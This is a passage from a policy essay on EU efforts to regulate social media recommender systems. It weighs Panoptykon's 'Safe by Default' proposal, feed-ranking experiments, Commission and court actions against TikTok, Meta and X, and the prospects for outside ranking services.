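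The commercial cost was also small. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a platform's existing ranking doesn't always maximise the time people spend there. But participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, especially with the news and stereotype feeds. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing or knowledge of the news. They expect a larger effect on polarisation if a platform changed the feed for everyone, since politicians and journalists would then have a reason to post differently. This is plausible, but an experiment that changes the feed only for scattered individuals can't confirm it.

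The trial only partly supports *Safe by Default*. The diverse-approval feed, which comes closest to Szymielewicz's bridging signals, was not one of the two that clearly worked. However, it relied on a language model's estimate of what average Republicans and Democrats would like, and the actual reactions of users with different views might be a better signal. The two feeds that re-ranked posts by tone show a way around the privacy problem, because the software needed to classify only the posts.

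Hiding toxic posts can worsen users' mental health. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues' *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), an extension hid toxic posts and comments from some of 664 desktop users for six weeks. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect. Hiding toxic content also made people feel lonelier, and the harm was greater for those who saw more posts from peers, which suggests that they had lost touch with what people around them were arguing about. The researchers did not measure the benefits to targets of abuse, and they don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating. They suggest warnings that users can click through and toxicity thresholds that users set for themselves. Both ideas fit Szymielewicz's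 proposals for friction and conscious choice better than they fit plans to clean up feeds on users' behalf.

### Long-term value and credible sources

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a March 2025 report by a group of researchers and policy experts, argues that users face a "false choice" between today's default and a chronological or non-personalised feed. KGI wants platforms to optimise for long-term user value, meaning results that match people's considered hopes and preferences. It compares a platform that learns only from clicks to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, not knowing that the guest is trying to eat more healthily. The platform would need other evidence of what users want, such as surveys and stated preferences.

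To check whether design changes serve people better, a platform would exempt a group of users from them for at least 12 months and compare that group with everyone else. It would publish the overall results, and an independent auditor would check the experiment. If the users who received the changes ended up less satisfied, the company could no longer present a rise in clicks as success. KGI's EU edition of *Better Feeds* (2025) extends the idea to the non-profiling feed under Article 38. That feed would favour posts that users in general find valuable, because a chronological feed can reward accounts that post constantly.

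Szymielewicz agrees with most of this. She repeats the crisps analogy and argues that a platform may be manipulating users, in breach of Article 25, if it systematically optimises for impulsive behaviour and gives them no meaningful way to express reasoned preferences. She also names *Better Feeds* and *Safe by Default* as a sound basis for replacing engagement-based ranking.

But the two proposals differ on behavioural data. KGI would still allow personalisation and some use of engagement data, whereas *Safe by Default* would keep behavioural profiling out of the default feed. This matters most for people who never fill in a survey or declare an interest. A platform could use their behaviour to predict what they would say they value, and might serve them better than a generic feed, but it would have to maintain the kind of profile that Szymielewicz wants switched off.

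They also differ in emphasis on what companies will do unprompted. KGI suggests that platforms would gain from the change because long-term value could improve retention, but Szymielewicz doubts that this incentive would be enough. The computer scientist Jonathan Stray, who led the ranking trial, gives a reason to share her doubt. He writes in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that ranking by engagement is already good for long-term retention, which is why companies do it. He adds that it isn't universally bad for users. People may keep returning to a service because they value it or out of habit, and retention figures alone cannot show which.

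Users' own preferences cannot settle which news outlets are credible. Szymielewicz discusses ranking outlets higher on political topics if they have transparent ownership and editorial standards. She concedes that agreeing on public, contestable criteria for quality is "easier said than done". The OSCE, an intergovernmental security organisation, warns that state-affiliated actors could misuse such privileges in countries with limited media freedom. A government-controlled broadcaster can publish its ownership and an editorial code while taking instructions from ministers, so a test based on those signals would also need some measure of independence.

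Ignoring sources would not make the ranking neutral. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm demotes posts by traditional media. YouTube tells regulators that its recommender systems raise "high-quality and trustworthy content", but Fabbri notes that its risk report doesn't explain how they do this. So platforms already judge sources in private. Published criteria would at least let an outlet challenge its ranking. Users who distrust both the platform's list and the government's would still need an alternative, which is part of the appeal of third-party recommender systems.

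## Has the Commission acted, and could outside algorithms achieve more?

The Commission enforces the DSA's risk duties against the largest platforms, so Szymielewicz had to win over officials in Brussels. She proposed the Recommender Systems Task Force in 2022 partly so that campaigners could share what they learned in Brussels. She says the idea was hard to turn into a working structure at first, but by 2023 the group "had leverage in talking to the European Commission". She doesn't name a decision that these talks changed. In August 2023, she and Głowacka addressed their briefing on systemic risks to the Commission.

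### Requests for a safer default

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, then proposed requiring social media video platforms to switch off profiling-based recommender systems by default, which was close to what Panoptykon had wanted in 2021. In early 2024, Panoptykon and 17 other organisations wrote to Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner then responsible for the DSA. In People vs Big Tech's *Letter to Commissioner Breton*, they urged him not to block the plan and to recommend the same default across the EU as a way of reducing risk under Article 35. They cited a national poll in which 82% of Irish people supported the measure. They also wanted platforms to open their networks to competing ranking services. The Irish regulator left the measure out of the Online Safety Code it adopted in October 2024, so the default never took effect.

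In People vs. Big Tech's March 2024 appeal ahead of the European elections, Szymielewicz called on the Commission to "use its powers under the DSA to define safe defaults". The election guidelines the Commission issued later that month were more modest. By Szymielewicz's account, the Commission recognised in them that recommender systems can shape public opinion, and suggested that platforms demote posts that fact-checkers have found false and accounts that repeatedly spread disinformation. A platform could demote both and still profile every user by default.

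### Proceedings against TikTok and Meta

Romania's presidential election gave the Commission a test case later that year. Călin Georgescu, a Russia-aligned candidate, rose from obscurity to front-runner after an influential TikTok campaign, which the Romanian intelligence services linked to foreign interference. The Commission opened an investigation into how TikTok had managed the risk of coordinated manipulation, particularly of its recommender system. The investigation was still open in February 2026, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026, but none concerned elections.

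The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. According to eucrim, X's "blue checkmark" for accounts breached Article 25, which bans deceptive interfaces. The breach did not concern how X ranks posts.

In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's infinite scroll and other addictive design features could push people into "autopilot mode", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". A second set, on the protection of minors, followed in July. That month the Commission also made preliminary findings on addictive design against Instagram and Facebook. The features at issue included infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission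 Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

The findings of 6 November 2026 come much closer to Szymielewicz's argument. They concern "rabbit holes" in TikTok's For You feed, where watching or liking videos about sadness or body image brings more of the same. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials described this as EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. The Commission considers TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective at reducing harmful recommendations. Joanna had the same problem with a similar button on Facebook. Chan (2026) reported in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its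 controls easier to reach.

*Safe by Default* would go further than the Commission. TikTok could drop viewing time from its formula and still rank videos by predicted likes, comments and shares. Giving explicit preferences more weight is also a smaller change than ranking by them alone, and the Commission hasn't asked for profiling to be off by default. The resemblance to Panoptykon's proposals doesn't show that Panoptykon influenced the case. Lisa Dittmer, who appears to work for Amnesty International, says the findings closely echo its two studies of TikTok. Her *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (2026) also calls for feeds built on stated preferences.

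TikTok's own risk assessment may help the Commission. In 2025 the company acknowledged that repeated exposure to similar videos could harm wellbeing even when each video complies with its rules, and it described software that spreads such videos out. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that TikTok didn't say how much repetition the software allows. To justify rating the remaining risk "medium", TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. That number doesn't show whether users still repeatedly see permitted videos on the same theme.

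None of the findings on feeds is final. TikTok can inspect the Commission's evidence and reply, and it has already called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company. Dittmer blames the slow pace partly on the DSA, because regulators must prove that a platform has broken the law without having first set clear design standards. She wants binding standards that companies would have to prove they meet.

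### Making the non-profiling feed usable

Dutch judges acted faster on the feed that Article 38 requires. Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a Dutch parliamentary election. It objected that Meta automatically returned users to the profiled feed, and that the non-profiling option was hard to find and lacked useful functions. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38 (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The judges did not accept that people choose to return to profiling by moving to another section of an app. They ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice across sections and sessions, and to make the option easy to reach.

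Meta argued that the order should lapse after the election, but also that it would need six to twelve months to comply. It changed the apps on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users didn't see the new version until at least mid-March. On 10 March the appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta then went to the Dutch Supreme Court, which had not ruled by the end of July. If Meta wins there, it may be able to return Dutch users to the interface it offers in the rest of the EU. In August, Bits of Freedom wrote in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that it had spent months checking whether Meta's apps complied with the ruling.

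The ruling allows a useful comparison between the Netherlands and neighbouring countries, though it doesn't change the default or improve the alternative feed. If many more people keep the non-profiling feed in the Netherlands, Meta's design was probably keeping people from using it. If hardly anyone does, the quality of the feed is more likely the problem.

In a similar dispute in Belgium, EDRi (2026) complained to the national regulator on 10 March 2026 that YouTube uses deceptive design to steer people towards its profiled recommendations. EDRi argues that Article 27(3)'s rule on easy access also applies to the option required by Article 38. The Dutch court took the same view, but Fabbri noted in July that the Commission had still not issued an official interpretation.

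### How an outside algorithm would work

Szymielewicz doubts that enforcement will be enough. In February 2026 she warned that the Commission may avoid risks, courts may read the DSA conservatively, and platforms may evade orders. She therefore called again for a market in which independent services compete to rank a platform's content, an idea Parliament had rejected in 2021.

Vertical interoperability lets an outside company replace one component of a service. Horizontal interoperability would connect separate networks, so that someone on Mastodon could follow a friend on Facebook. ARTICLE 19 and People vs Big Tech's *Algorithmic plurality*, to which Panoptykon contributed, describes how vertical interoperability would work for a user. A person joining Instagram would be asked whether Instagram or another provider should rank their feed, and could use Instagram's messaging either way.

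Szymielewicz wants providers to have access to a platform's content and its social graph, the record of who is connected to whom. Her essay doesn't specify the exchange of data, but a basic version could work like this:

1. The user chooses a provider, tells it which topics or goals matter, and authorises the platform to share data with it.
2. The platform sends the provider a set of candidate posts, with details such as author and time, and a list of the accounts the user follows.
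3. The provider scores the posts by its own rules and sends back an ordered list of post identifiers.
4. The platform removes illegal posts, inserts adverts and displays the rest in that order.
5. The platform records the user's reactions, and passes them to the provider only if the user agrees.

The second step determines how much control the platform gives up. Suppose the platform gathers 500 candidate posts by predicted engagement, and 300 of them are about illness because the user once lingered on such posts. An outside provider could move those 300 to the bottom, but it couldn't recommend a local news story that the platform never sent. To offer a substantially different feed, the provider would need to search the platform's content itself or set the rules for gathering candidates.

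Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol, has offered custom feeds since 2023. An outside developer's software reads the public stream of posts and returns a list of post identifiers, and Bluesky's app fetches and displays those posts. This shows that outside algorithms can work on a live network. But Bluesky designed its system for outside feeds, whereas Facebook or TikTok would have to open up a system built for their own algorithms, probably against their will.

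Szymielewicz also suggests a simpler arrangement in which people read a platform through an independent app. She cites the apps that outside developers built for Twitter and Reddit. Their history shows why she wants a legal right. Twitter banned such apps in January 2023, and several popular Reddit apps closed that summer after Reddit began charging heavily for access to its data.

### Where the three legal routes stand

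No EU law yet requires a large platform to accept an outside ranking service. Szymielewicz hoped to begin with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the most powerful technology companies ("gatekeepers"). Article 7 already requires gatekeepers to make their messaging services work with rival ones, and the law required the Commission to consider extending that duty to social networks. Panoptykon supported the extension and also wanted users to be able to replace core functions such as the ranking algorithm. *DMA@2 Towards Stronger Governance and Evaluation* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank CERRE, found no need to extend the messaging duty to social networks.

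In April 2026 the Commission decided against the extension. According to the European Commission's *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose*, a study had found "no clear demand for interoperability between designated social networks". That is weak evidence about demand for outside algorithms, because someone who doesn't want to follow TikTok accounts from Facebook may still want a different ranking on both. The Commission promised to keep monitoring the market, but its next compulsory review isn't due until 2029. The think tank FOTI argues that it could act sooner by building on Article 6(7), which requires gatekeepers to let outside companies connect to their operating systems and virtual assistants. After a market investigation, FOTI argues, the Commission could extend this requirement to social networks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

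Szymielewicz had also hoped that the Digital Fairness Act would cover the manipulative designs that Article 25 of the DSA exempts. The Commission proposed this consumer law on 11 November 2026, and it would cover them, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 10 of the proposal uses wording similar to Article 25's but applies to every business with an online interface.

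She had also wanted people to have a right to use software they choose with social media platforms, and a right to "fair optimisation", which would let them choose between meaningfully different ways of ranking. Article 17 of the proposal addresses compulsive use more narrowly, by requiring companies to let users switch off features such as autoplay and uninterrupted scrolling. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), an EDRi adviser compares the result to cookie banners, which leave users to protect themselves through repeated choices. She notes that 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions,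 and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.

The third route is the DSA itself. Szymielewicz wants the Commission to enforce Article 27(3) first, and then to read Article 27 more broadly to encourage platforms to offer a choice of third-party recommender systems. The broader reading looks like a weak basis for forcing platforms to do so, since the article doesn't oblige them to create new options and Parliament rejected an explicit right to outside services.

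Guidance under Article 35 is more promising. The Commission could recommend outside ranking as one way to reduce risks, although platforms would not have to adopt it. Failing that, Szymielewicz points to a revision of the DSA planned for 2027, which could strengthen Article 27. Such a change would need agreement from Parliament and the Council.

### Privacy, cost and take-up

Users can consent to share their own data, but their feeds consist mostly of posts by other people, who may not have consented. Bluesky largely avoids this problem because posts there are public. On Facebook, someone may have shared a diagnosis with 50 friends without ever agreeing to let a ranking company read it. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a quiz app installed by a few hundred thousand people collected data on tens of millions of their Facebook friends. Reviglio (2025), in *Making Media Pluralism Work in the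 Age of Algorithms*, also reports the concern that outside algorithms would expose more user data to third parties.

Lawmakers could limit providers to public posts. That would work reasonably well on TikTok or YouTube, but on Facebook it would leave out much of what people joined to see. Alternatively, the provider's software could run on the platform's servers or the user's phone, so that private posts never reach the provider. Regulators could also license providers. The UK's Open Rights Group, in Kirkwood's *Making Platforms Accountable Empowering Users & Creating Safety* (2025), cites Open Banking, which lets customers share their account data with other companies, as proof that compulsory access can work. The comparison is useful, but a bank statement contains far less about other people than a Facebook feed does.

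Funding is a harder problem. A platform can still pay for hosting if it keeps inserting adverts and people don't spend much less time there. The ranking trial led by Jonathan Stray suggests that they might not, since its alternative feeds barely changed daily use. The outside provider must also pay to run software that scores hundreds of posts each time a user opens the app. Charging a subscription would limit the benefit to people willing to pay, while selling advertising would give the provider the same incentive as the platform to keep people scrolling. Public broadcasters or foundations could fund services, which would suit Szymielewicz's aim of ranking in the public interest, but her essay includes no estimate of the cost.

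Perhaps few people would switch anyway. Reviglio asks whether the average user would embrace such a system, and how new algorithms could compete with ones that platforms have optimised for years. To raise take-up, ARTICLE 19 and People vs Big Tech would have users choose an algorithm when they create a profile, with the platform's own available only to those who opt in. Platforms would have to ask existing users separately. The Irish poll suggests that many people who would never look for another feed would still welcome a safer default, so changing the default would probably reach far more of them than a market in algorithms.

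Outside algorithms could help people whom the main feed serves badly, even if only a modest number of people switch. *Fairness for niche users and providers* simulates markets in which users choose their algorithm. It builds on earlier simulations in which people with unusual tastes benefited, as did the creators who serve them. It also examines how the results depend on what happens to a user's profile after a switch, which matters for Szymielewicz's proposal because a provider with no information about a new user may make poor recommendations at first. But the simulated users switch according to rules that the researchers wrote, so the results can't predict how many real people would switch.

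### Harmful feeds and diversity

Some outside feeds could be worse than the platform's own. A provider might collect extreme dieting videos that are all legal and within the platform's rules, so the platform's filters would not remove them. Szymielewicz wants access to be "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory", which could make it difficult for the platform to refuse such a provider. The provider would probably also be too small to fall under the DSA's duty to assess systemic risks. Defenders of the idea can reply that a small feed does less damage and that its users are free to leave. But the feed may attract the people most at risk, so lawmakers would need to attach safety conditions to access.

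Reviglio's main objection is that offering people many algorithms doesn't guarantee that they encounter a wide range of views. Szymielewicz hopes for services that promote social dialogue and quality journalism, but partisan groups could enter the same market and offer their supporters a feed without dissenting views. People also have little reason to look for views they don't know they are missing. Reviglio therefore welcomes a choice of providers but considers it insufficient, and also wants standards that build diversity into the large platforms' own algorithms and interfaces.
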